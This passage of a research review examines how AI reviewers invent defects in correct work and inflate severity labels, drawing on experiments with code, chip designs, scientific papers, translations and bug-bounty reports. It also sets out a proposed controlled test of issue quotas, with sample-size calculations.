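A reviewer may also invent defects because it lacks the information that would rule them out. If this were the only cause, removing the quota would not reduce the number of invented defects, and the designer should give the reviewer more context instead.

Reviewers make false objections even without a quota. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models rejected correct code. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models reviewed code that describes computer chips. The ten listed models rejected at least 96% of the 114 faulty designs, usually for the right reason, but models also routinely rejected correct designs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave review agents code from before and after developers fixed a known vulnerability. When an agent's only finding on the original code correctly identified the vulnerability,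 it reported nothing on the fixed code only 44% of the time. Some of the findings on fixed code may have been real, since the experiment checked only for the original vulnerability.

Giving a model better information sometimes helps. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) measured how often GPT-4.1 marked correct medical sentences as errors. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms only modestly, but examples retrieved for their relevance reduced them substantially. In *PatRe* (2026), models acting as patent examiners rejected many applications they should have allowed. On one measure, they did best with a summary of the correct reference documents, somewhat worse with documents found by search, and much worse with no documents.

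Reviewers that can test their suspicions may invent very little. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed software patches. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 showed either a specific input and its result or a command the reviewer had run. The dataset counted 27 of the rejected patches as correct, but in 24 of those cases the reviewer had identified a real defect, usually one that was also in the developers' official fix. Of the other three claimed defects, one did not occur and two were impossible to verify. The data do not include the same reviewers without the ability to run code, so they can't show how much that ability helped.

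Missing information did not always increase false alarms, however. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models used a register of amendments to check whether the clauses cited in answers were still in force. Removing half the links from the register raised the false-alarm rate from 23% to 25% for one model and left it at 43% for another. Incorrect links seemed to have a larger effect. Without a register, the first model raised false alarms on six of nine correct answers and the second on four. With a register containing a false link, these counts rose to nine and eight. The nine answers covered only three clauses, so this effect is a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

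Barali and Paudel's results are the best evidence that missing context doesn't fully explain invented findings. Each model received the same complete document with and without a minimum number of items, so it had all the information it needed both times. When a model had listed exactly the right items without a minimum, adding one made it pad the list about 35% of the time. But more than a third of all lists made without a minimum were also too long, so a designer who removes a quota should still expect some false findings.

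The quota and the missing context may also reinforce each other, since a reviewer that cannot see the rest of a program can raise plausible objections when the quota requires one more finding. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could have the model review the same clean controls under four conditions, with and without a quota and with and without the surrounding code. If the quota still produced fabricated findings when the reviewer had the surrounding code, designers could not make the quota safe by supplying more context.

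## What experiments show about defects reported in correct work

No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same work and changed only the minimum number of findings they had to report. Barali and Paudel changed only a required minimum, but their models were copying items out of documents, not reviewing work. The closest experiments on reviewing changed how many comments the reviewer made, what it had to write besides a verdict, or how detailed its instructions were. These apply to quotas only by analogy, and the analogy weakens roughly in the order listed.

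### Turning the number of comments up and down

McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing an issue quota in 2024, because the search that produced CriticGPT's critiques had a length modifier that gave extra credit for each quoted passage. The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which produced critiques with about two, three, four and five quoted passages.

Contractors compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique covered the serious problems and whether it contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. Settings that favoured longer critiques led to better coverage of the serious problems but also to more spurious claims. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training, because testing this would have meant collecting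 a separate set of training data at each setting, which was too expensive.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

These results come from models in the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. Every program in this comparison also contained a bug that a person had already found, so the trade-off does not show what the critic would have reported about correct code.

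### Asking for an explanation and a fix

For *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged one program at a time against the written requirement, without running it.

The models received three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, a specific explanation and a corrected program.

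Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive result, so they call the rejection of a correct program a "false negative". To someone using a reviewer, this is a false alarm. The correct program is a clean control, so rejecting it means claiming at least one defect that does not exist. Their "false positive" is a buggy program that the reviewer accepted, which is a missed defect.

The table gives their results for the two larger benchmarks. Each cell lists three percentages, for the verdict alone, with an explanation, and with an explanation and a fix.

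| Model | Correct code rejected, HumanEval | Correct code rejected, MBPP | Buggy code accepted, HumanEval | Buggy code accepted, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 59 / 73 | 36 / 74 / 88 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 23 / 34 | 35 / 35 / 40 | 9 / 7 / 5 | 10 / 11 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 34 / 36 | 59 / 56 / 62 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 87 / 84 | 75 / 92 / 88 | 17 / 7 / 6 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
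| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 / 31 / 49 | 61 / 48 / 74 | 7 / 15 / 5 | 5 / 7 / 4 |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt than when it gave only a verdict. This was also true on QuixBugs, where the false rejection rate rose from 40% to 50% for Claude and from 52.5% to 77.5% for Llama. Asking for an explanation but not a fix greatly increased false rejections by GPT-4o and Llama, but reduced them for Mistral. Adding the request for a fix then increased them for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting nearly everything.

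GPT-4o rejected 184 correct MBPP programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the fullest. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. With the fullest prompt, it therefore caught at most 19 more buggy programs but also rejected 267 more correct ones, so only about 7% of the additional rejections were right.

If a missed defect is 100 times as bad as a false finding, as in the earlier example, the stricter prompt is justified when more than about 1% of its additional rejections are right. In this experiment 7% were right, but half of the programs were buggy. If only one program in 20 were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.4% would be right, and the stricter prompt would not be justified.

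All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that answered without hidden reasoning could not have rejected a program because of a supposed problem it found while writing its explanation. The request itself probably made rejection more likely, since asking for a fix, like setting a quota, suggests that something is wrong. Unlike a strict quota, though, the prompts always let a model answer yes. Under the fullest prompt, answering yes even saved it work, because it had to explain and repair only what it rejected.

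Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason given. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without a testable example. In another 14% it added a requirement, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as counting one item too few, and in 12% it misread the specification. Complaints about style and speed were rare. The reviewers therefore fabricated findings much more often than they reported trivial ones, although a reviewer that has to fill a list might report trivial findings more readily than one that has to justify a rejection.

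GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program that its own explanation supported. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check every model's answers, including its own, for contradictions between verdict and explanation. It found 61 in its own answers, and in 93% of these it had rejected the program and then described code that met the requirement. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually approved a program and then described defects in it.

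The evidence that the prompt affects false rejections is stronger for some models than for others. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the fullest prompt, as the baseline for a filter that tests each proposed fix by running it. In this set, Gemini's false rejection rates on the three benchmarks were 25%, 30% and 20%, all lower than when it gave only a verdict, so its apparent increase may have been chance. Claude's rate on HumanEval was 36% in the first set and 46% in the second, under the same prompt. The other four models still rejected more correct code under the fullest prompt than under the shortest, and for GPT-4o the gap was far too large to be explained by variation of this size.

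The request for a fix may not be the only cause, because the fullest prompt also asked the reviewer to refer to particular lines or behaviours and told it to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025.

### Newer models and the order of the answer

*RTLReviewBench* used the same kind of matched pairs with mostly newer models. Each of 12 reviewers judged 114 correct chip designs and 114 faulty ones against their specifications. Together, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed 59 bugs, so false alarms were still the more common error.

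The best reviewers rarely rejected correct designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 5.3%, compared with 28.9% for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Larger models did not always raise fewer false alarms, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than Haiku 5.5. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering made no difference. A designer therefore has to measure the current reviewer's own error rate on clean controls rather than assume it matches GPT-4o's.

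The experiment also helps explain why asking for explanations had uneven effects in Jin and Chen's results. Its standard output format put the verdict before the reason. For three models that gave short answers, the researcher tested putting the reason first, telling the model to trace the design's signals and timing step by step, and doing both.

Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of eight points. Telling the model to trace the logic but still give its verdict first tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about a point. Combining the two changes worked best, raising accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

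In 15 responses where the verdict came first, models gave a verdict, worked through the design and concluded the opposite. They got all 15 cases right when they gave the reason first. An explanation therefore seems to help when the reviewer can still change its verdict. A quota of three sets the minimum number of findings before the reviewer reads the work, so careful reasoning may have little effect on the number it reports. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do by having the reviewer write its analysis before it fills in a list with a minimum length.

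Asking each of three models five times and using the majority verdict left accuracy unchanged or slightly worse. All five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the designs. Similarly, in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model reviewed diagrams of how premises support or undercut a conclusion. It objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and its verdict varied across three identical calls for only 6.2% of them.

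False objections therefore tend to recur on the same items, which matters for programs that rerun a review until it contains a finding. The earlier calculation assumed that every pass over clean work had the same independent chance of a false finding, which is probably only roughly true in practice. Some clean items would draw an objection on almost every pass, and others would go through many passes without one.

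### Evidence that false findings can be uncommon

AI reviewers of scientific papers produced relatively few false findings in an experiment reported in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and planted errors in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general argument of each of the others, 357 errors in total. They then tested 12 reviewing systems.

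The researchers estimated how often the reviewers invented problems by examining reviews of the unaltered copies. A model extracted each clear claim that something was wrong, called a flag. Other models, given the relevant papers, judged flags about citations and general issues, while software checked calculations and equations. The false-positive rate is the share of flags judged clearly false.

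On the astrophysics papers, every system except two small open-weight ones had a rate below 9%. On the machine-learning papers, six of the nine other systems were below 10%, and the other three ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Excluding the weakest systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

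The researchers also compared two prompts. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the structured prompt was 978 lines long, with detailed instructions for checking each part of the paper. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5's reviews of the machine-learning papers.

| | One-sentence prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 15 unaltered copies | 131 | 69 |
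| Flags judged false | 12 | 9 |
| Share of flags judged false | 9% | 13% |
| Planted errors found in the altered copies | 63.9% | 81.1% |

With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 found more of the planted errors and made fewer false claims. The share of its claims that were false still rose from 9% to 13%, because the prompt had removed many flags about general issues, which were usually right. The percentages alone would therefore make the structured prompt look worse for authors than it was. The counts are also small enough that chance could explain the difference. In astrophysics, the same change of prompt lowered GPT-5.5's false share from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 1.0% to 5.2%.

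These figures are good evidence that a detailed demand for scrutiny need not produce many invented problems, but they are weaker evidence about error-free work. An unaltered preprint has no planted errors but may contain many of its own, which would give a reviewer real problems to report instead of invented ones. The rate also leaves out claims the judges found ambiguous, and it does not count true but trivial remarks as false. One of the 12 systems was the researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, whose mathematics module also decided whether flags about mathematics were false. People checked only one paper by hand, and they checked whether reviewers had found the planted errors, not whether the flags on the unaltered copy were false.

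Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Truths and A Lie?* that the share of real problems models missed could be far higher than the share of problem-free cases they wrongly flagged. They gave models 13 engineering requirements (statements of what a system must do) for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had first agreed which requirements were ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise deficient. Pairing each requirement with each of nine categories gave 117 cells, of which about 26% were marked.

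Over 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems, a low detection rate of the kind a quota is meant to raise. It also falsely flagged 11% of the cells that the evaluators had left blank. The best Anthropic model in the study found 47% of the problems with the same rate of false flags.

Even with a median false-flag rate of 11%, only about half of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be correct. About 30 of the 117 cells contained a problem and 87 did not, so at the median rates the model would flag about 10 cells correctly and another 10 falsely. "No Issues" appears to have been one of the nine categories, so some of the false flags may be requirements that the model wrongly approved. Results also varied widely under an unchanged prompt. The share of problems found ranged from 13% to 50%, and the false-flag rate ranged from 8% to 21%. An experimenter who ran each prompt once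 could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

Asking models for a second look also produced few false claims in an experiment in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026). Two models reviewed eight code files with planted defects, three times each, and then revised their own lists. They could keep, correct, add or drop findings and had no minimum to meet. The total number of claims rose from 146 to 178 in one version of the set-up and from 136 to 192 in another. A separate model judged none of the 178 claims false and one of the 192.

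This is evidence that pressure to look again doesn't always lead reviewers to make things up. But Kwon wrote the files for the experiment, all of them contained defects, and the scoring model judged whether claims were true, not whether they were worth making. The second look also found the planted defect in only three more of the 24 runs in one version and two more in the other, and all five came from a single file. Most of the extra claims were about something other than the planted defect, and some could have been true but not worth reporting.

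### When the correct work is not correct

A measured rate of false findings is accurate only if the experimenter is right about which work is sound. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how a mistake about this can make real findings look false. Its judges checked answers against source passages. Some answers avoided a false claim that the experimenters had tried to induce, so a judge that flagged one appeared to have raised a false alarm. People examined 25 of these cases and found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22. Two of the others were labelling mistakes and one was unclear, so none was a confirmed false alarm.

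The argument diagrams had a similar problem. The reviewer made 261 objections to parts of the supposedly correct diagrams, but 218 of them concerned values that a program had filled in mechanically, and most of those objections were right. The researchers counted only objections to the parts that people had annotated, to avoid treating flaws in their own data as the reviewer's errors.

Work labelled as faulty can also turn out to be correct. An inspection of the original 120 pairs in *RTLReviewBench* found that six of the "buggy" designs worked and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had supposedly missed, and the benchmark's main results exclude them. All 12 reviewers reported defects in only one of the correct designs, and its specification did not match the reference design. When every reviewer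 objects to the same clean control, an experimenter should recheck the control before counting the objections as fabricated.

The opposite mistake is to credit a reviewer for a finding it got right by luck. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* compares three rules for deciding whether a reviewer caught a known fault: it reported anything at all, it named the right clause, or it named the right clause for the right reason. Under a quota, a reviewer that follows its instructions always reports something, so its recall under the most lenient rule would be 100% even if it had not read the work.

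In an audit in *RTLReviewBench*, 94% of the explanations given with correct rejections overall identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained what was wrong in only 41%. A test of quotas should therefore credit a reviewer with finding a planted defect only if it describes that defect.

### A direct test of quotas

A direct test would give the same reviewer the same items under six different instructions and keep everything else the same, including the output format, surrounding context and number of passes. The format would have to allow an empty list in every condition, since otherwise even the condition without a quota would require at least one reported issue.

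| Instruction | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No required number | How many false findings the reviewer reports anyway |
| At least one finding | The effect of ruling out a zero-finding report |
| At least three findings | The effect of an ordinary quota |
| At least ten findings | Whether filler grows with the minimum |
| At least three, but fewer if there are fewer | Whether permission removes the pressure |
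| At most three findings | Whether mentioning the number three is enough to change the count |

The cap is there because models may follow any number they are given, as Yang's experiment on grammatical errors suggests. If reviewers reported more false findings under both the minimum and the cap, the number itself would be a likely cause. If they did so only under the minimum, a likely cause would be the requirement to report that many issues.

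Half of the items would be clean controls and half would contain planted defects. Small functions with exhaustive tests would make good controls. Some defective items should have one defect and others five or more, so that a minimum of three is above the real number in some and below it in others. The defects should also be hard to find, because a quota can't help much if the reviewer already finds almost every defect without one. In *RTLReviewBench*, reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs that models had made while writing designs, but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program had created by changing a single operator in the same designs.

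People who score the findings should not know which instruction produced them. A list of ten findings reveals the condition even when the prompt is hidden, so the experimenter should split up the lists, shuffle the findings from all conditions together, and have people score them one at a time as real, trivial or fabricated. If a review finds a real defect in a clean control, the experimenter should remove that control from every condition so that no prompt benefits from it.

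The main outcome would be the share of clean controls that draw at least one fabricated finding. Suppose this is 10% without a quota, close to the rate at which the reviewer objected to correct argument diagrams, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 30%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of clean controls needed in each condition is

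n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

where 0.2 is the average of the two rates. This is small enough for one person to run in a few days, though scoring the findings would take longer. Comparing each of the five other instructions with the baseline gives chance five opportunities to produce a result. Requiring a 1% level for each comparison would allow for this and raise the number to about 92.

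The formula assumes that the items are independent, and reviewing 21 functions three times each does not produce 62 independent items. Kwon's experiment shows what can happen when items are not independent. One version of the two-pass review found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. If all 48 runs are treated as independent, the p-value is 0.017, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The result would then be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

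But the 24 runs came from only eight files, and repeated runs on the same file mostly had the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up, the reviewer found the defect either every time or never. When Kwon counted each file once, the two-pass review did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If the methods were equally good, five differences would all point the same way with a probability of

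2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which misses the 5% standard. A comparison with an outside reviewing tool changed even more, from 0.019 to 0.109. More runs on the same eight files would not have solved the problem, and Kwon estimated that the study needed 12 to 25 files.

The same arithmetic applies to the quota test. If we assume, for illustration, that reviews of the same function have a correlation of 0.8, three reviews of each function provide much less information than three reviews of different functions. The number of reviews needed grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 2.6, from 62 to about 161 in each condition. The experimenter would still need 54 functions, only eight fewer than with one review per function, so it is better to write more functions than to repeat reviews.

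Repeating a condition would still help measure how much results vary between identical runs. Two of Kwon's set-ups used the same first-pass prompt, but the reviewer found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs in one and 20 of 24 in the other. If a quota changed the results by a similar amount in a single round of testing, its effect would be hard to distinguish from this variation. Running all six conditions in mixed order over the same period would at least keep a change in the model or its settings from affecting only one of them.

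Scoring errors can do as much damage as dependent runs. Kwon's first round of hand scoring counted three, one, one and one claims in four runs with empty answers. In a test of quotas, this mistake would make reports with no findings appear to have some, hiding the difference the experiment was meant to measure. Kwon replaced the hand scoring with a model and tested it on 12 genuine claims and 12 altered to be false. The model rejected all 12 false claims and kept 11 of the genuine ones, with no false rejections. An earlier version of this check had used labels that revealed which claims were false, so a perfect score could have come from reading the labels. An experimenter testing quotas could mix known true and false findings, under neutral labels, into those to be scored, and include some empty reviews to check that each counts as zero.

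## How severity labels drift upward

A reviewer can identify a real defect and still overstate its severity. Scoring each finding as real, trivial or fabricated doesn't catch this error, yet people and programs often act on the severity label before they read the finding.

A merge gate, a script that blocks changes with serious findings, may stop a change over one Important finding but let through another with ten Nits. The label also affects which findings get fixed first and which ones a busy author reads. Anthropic's Code Review sorts findings by severity, and under its sample instructions, the reviewer opens with "No blocking issues" if it found only Nits. On bug-bounty platforms, where outside researchers report security flaws for a reward, severity can affect how soon the vendor deals with a report and how much the researcher earns.

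Severity labels that are too high do harm even when every finding is true. Suppose a review lists ten real defects, two of them serious. If the reviewer labels only those two HIGH, the programmer knows where to start, but if it labels eight HIGH, the programmer has to read all eight to find the serious ones.

### Three meanings of drift

"Drift" can loosely mean a constant upward bias, where the reviewer labels defects too high by about the same amount every time. An experimenter can detect this bias by comparing the reviewer's labels with adjudicated labels, which competent people assign after checking each finding.

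It can also mean a rise over repeated reviews, such as when a reviewer calls a defect LOW on the first pass and MEDIUM on the fourth. To measure this, the experimenter has to compare labels for the same defect, because the mix of findings can change between passes. For example, Anthropic suggests that in repeat reviews the reviewer suppress new Nits after the first pass and post only Important findings. The share of new findings labeled Important would then rise to 100%, even if the reviewer applied the same standard as before.

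Severity labels can also rise because a rule demands serious findings. If a reviewer is told to "report at least one HIGH issue" in a file whose only defect is a misleading comment, it must either break the rule or label the comment HIGH. Experimenters can measure this effect by comparing the labels a reviewer gives the same work with and without the rule.

An ordinary issue quota sets a minimum number of findings but doesn't specify their severity. It could lower the average severity if the reviewer fills its list with LOW findings, like the incomplete file list in the BMad example. But if the designer requires at least three findings and also tells the reviewer to post only Important ones, it has to report at least three Important findings. Without the minimum, it could follow that instruction by submitting an empty report.

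### How "crashes on an empty list" becomes HIGH

The reviewer of the mean function correctly notes that an empty list causes a division error. A HIGH label would be justified if a caller passed an empty list, nothing caught the error, and a service people depend on stopped working. The reviewer assumes all three without checking, and the specification rules out passing an empty list. Lowering the label to LOW because empty lists are rare would also be wrong, since the finding would still be fabricated.

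If the specification did not say "non-empty", the right label would depend on where the function runs. In a script that someone runs by hand, the crash might waste a minute, while in a payment system it might stop customers from paying. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer that sees only the code has to guess the consequence.

### Severity scores in bug-bounty reports

The most direct evidence of an upward bias comes from security. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) collected 4,281 public reports from the bug-bounty platforms Huntr and HackerOne. They tested models on 240 of the Huntr reports, each with a vendor-validated rating under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). To rate a flaw, an assessor chooses values for several metrics, such as how much access an attacker needs and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. A formula turns these values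 into a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to a level of None, Low, Medium, High or Critical.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, with four prompting strategies, and fine-tuned a small model. At best, prompting alone gave the correct severity level for 119 of 240 reports (49.58%). Always answering Medium would have been correct for 94 (39%). Fine-tuning raised accuracy to at most 56.25%, which the researchers call an optimistic upper bound because they chose the best configuration on the same benchmark.

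The models overestimated severity far more often than they underestimated it. The table compares the vendor-validated count at each level with the range of counts across the eight models when the prompt included worked examples. Of the remaining reports, 94 were Medium and one was None.

| Level | Reports at this level | Reports that each model put there |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 43 | 2 to 46 |
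| High | 77 | 75 to 123 |
| Low | 25 | at most 10 |

None of the eight models recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports, and seven put too many reports in the High class. But at least one model labelled only two reports Critical, and some moved Critical reports down to High, so the models did not simply raise every report by one level.

Random mistakes would not explain the overall upward drift. Half of the reports were High or Critical and only 26 were Low or None, so random mistakes had more room to lower labels than to raise them. The near-total failure on Low reports is weaker evidence of drift, because any mistake on a Low report is likely to raise its label.

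The tested models were old by late 2026, and their accuracy did not rise steadily with capability. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, reached at most 45.42%, while some models with about 7 billion parameters reached 42–44% when given examples.

### Missing information and the worst case

Feng and colleagues argue that models give higher scores when a report leaves something out. Assessors using CVSS are supposed to score what the evidence supports, but the models often described a report as incomplete and then scored it for the worst plausible outcome. A low score implies that an attack would not work or would do little, and reports rarely contain the facts to establish this. The models did worst on flaws whose severity depends on context, such as file uploads, where the consequence depends on what the uploaded file can do.

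Models also treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, for instance to install a remote login key. The validated rating listed no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that produced a usable rating scored confidentiality loss as High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. A reviewer makes the same kind of leap when it reasons from a division error to an outage.

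The models' third mistake was to treat severe damage as a sign that the scope had changed. Scope is a metric that records whether an attack crosses from one security authority to another. In an example from the CVSS specification, an attacker uses a flaw in Microsoft Word to compromise all of a computer's system files, and the scope is unchanged. All eight models labeled it as changed. A newer model labeled it correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

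The researchers derived these explanations from a close reading of four reports. They did not add the missing facts to the other reports and measure whether the scores fell, so the evidence for the cause is much weaker than the evidence for the bias. More context can also raise a label correctly. In an example from Anthropic, a panel on an insurer's website requests data every time it redraws. This looks like a minor inefficiency to a reviewer who hasn't read the project plan. The plan requires stored results because an older system allows only 50 requests a second, which makes the finding Important.

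In a small follow-up, whether a model's severity score was too high could depend on which published label counted as correct. One report described a missing password check when a user changes an account's email address. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After another model reorganised the report to separate evidence from claims, Opus scored it 4.2. The published labels were 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, so Opus's first score was too low by Huntr's label and too high by the database's. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports.

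### Translation errors and image descriptions

Models do not overrate severity in every setting. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 English–Russian translations in which professional linguists had marked errors and rated their severity from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. Three experts annotated each translation independently. The researchers used two experts' annotations as the reference and scored the third's the same way as the models' to get a human baseline.

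The second column of the table gives the share of the reference's major errors that each rater found, whatever severity it assigned. The third counts only those the rater scored 3 or higher, which allows for a rating one level too low. The last gives the number of errors that the rater itself called major.

| Rater | Major errors found | Found and rated 3 or higher | Errors called major, per translation |
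|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 6.12 |

The difference between the second and third columns represents major errors that a rater found but rated 1 or 2. The third expert gave these low ratings to about 17% of the major errors they found, and GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini did so for between 16% and 21%. Popov and colleagues conclude that both people and models substantially underrate major errors.

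Part of this apparent underrating comes from starting with errors that the reference calls major. A second rater who disagrees about an error near the top of the scale will usually rate it lower, just as one who disagrees about a bug-bounty report labeled Low will usually rate it higher. The last column avoids this problem by counting all the errors that each rater called major. GPT-5.4 used the label about 1.5 times as often as the expert, DeepSeek-V3.2 used it about six times as often, and Opus used it less often than the expert. Of DeepSeek's major labels, 15% matched a major error in the reference, compared with 65% of the expert's.

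In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 25 university students with four models. They took correct Chinese descriptions of images and changed one character in each to introduce an error about a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. The students and models then scored each faulty description from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse descriptions. They saw the image in one condition and a correct description in the other.

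The students scored gender errors lowest, followed by colour, age and clothing type. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models also scored gender errors lowest but gave colour errors much higher scores than the students did. The researchers' statistical model put GPT-4o's average score for colour errors at an estimated 48 when it was given the image, compared with 33 for the students. GPT-4o scored age errors lower than the students did, at 46 compared with 53.

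In the text-only condition, GPT-4o was more lenient about all four kinds of error. Its average quality score for colour errors rose to 79, while the students' average was 38. The same model can therefore appear too harsh or too lenient depending on the kind of error and the input it receives. These were quality scores rather than severity labels, and nobody had to decide whether to block or repair anything.

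### The direction in each setting

The evidence supports an upward bias in severity labels for security reports written by someone else, at least in older models. Leading models labelled the severity of translation errors roughly as experts did, though some of their labels were higher or lower. In image descriptions, whether models overstated or understated severity depended on the error and the input.

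Code review is probably closest to the security setting, because both involve reasoning from a flaw to its possible effects. But a bounty report comes from a researcher who may earn more for a severe flaw, so some of the exaggeration may already be in the text. A model reviewing code writes its own account of the defect and then labels it, and none of these studies measured whether that reduces or increases the bias.

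None of the three studies tested an issue quota, so a link between quotas and higher severity labels remains a hypothesis. A reviewer that finds too few serious problems may fill the quota with speculative ones and rate them too high because their worst cases are easy to imagine. It could equally fill the quota with minor findings and correctly label them LOW.

There is also little evidence that severity labels rise over repeated reviews. When Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review its own output and add any errors it had missed, it found 80.3% of the major errors in the reference, up from 74.7%. Of the errors it labeled major, 59.4% matched a major error in the reference, down from 63.5%. They tested only one extra pass, and the drop could reflect invented errors as well as inflated labels.

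In another test, experts revised their annotations after reading a report combining three models' output. They marked 1.44 more errors per translation on average, but only 0.11 more major ones. The share of errors they called major fell slightly, from about 18% to 16%. People who recheck their work with a model's help may therefore add mostly minor findings, though the test provides little evidence about a model reviewing alone.

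### Defining and assigning the levels

If a prompt asks for low, medium or high severity without defining them, the reviewer has to supply its own scale. Anthropic defines an Important finding as a bug that the author should fix before merging, and a Nit as a minor issue worth fixing but not blocking. Its sample instructions for a backend service tell the reviewer to reserve Important for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent the team from undoing a release, and to call style and naming problems Nits at most. Anthropic says the default suits production code and that a prototype may need a much narrower definition of Important.

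The service's remaining label, "Pre-existing", records where a bug came from rather than how serious it is, so a severe old security flaw and a small old mistake get the same label. This keeps old bugs out of the count of Important findings, so a merge gate doesn't penalise an author for someone else's mistake, but the team can't use the label to decide which old bug to fix first. BMad gives each finding a severity and then separately decides whether to fix it now or defer it because the change did not cause it.

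Examples can show a reviewer where each severity level begins and ends, but they don't always improve its labels. Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 detailed definitions of the error types and severity levels, and 55.2% of its major labels matched major errors in the reference. Adding short examples of the error types raised that share to 66.3%, but the same change lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share from 78.3% to 74.2%. The models in the bug-bounty test missed nearly all of the Low reports even though they had examples. A team should therefore test its examples on the reviewer it uses.

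Reviewers can also report findings before anyone assigns a severity label. In Tessl's copy of BMad's review skill, each finding includes a location, the problem or the condition that exposes it, a proposed fix and a possible consequence. The instructions forbid reviewers from adding a severity, priority or ranking. In BMad Method's code-review process, triage assigns a severity of low, medium or high only after checking the claimed consequence.

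For the mean function, triage would dismiss the empty-list finding before choosing a label. The order matters because a reviewer that has already written HIGH may generate arguments for that label, and the label may influence a later checker. BMad's developers have not published a comparison showing how much the change improved their labels.

An exaggerated account in the "possible consequence" field can still carry over into triage. Feng and colleagues tried to limit this by quoting the reporter's claims in a field the model was told not to score, separate from what the attacker could demonstrably do. In the email-address example, Opus's response still included the possible takeover after this change, but gave it less weight.

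The correction can also push scores too low. After the reorganisation, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 because it rated the one file the demonstration had created rather than the attacker's ability to write files. A sound label should reflect what the defect makes possible under the stated conditions, which is more than the single effect someone observed but less than every later event someone can imagine.

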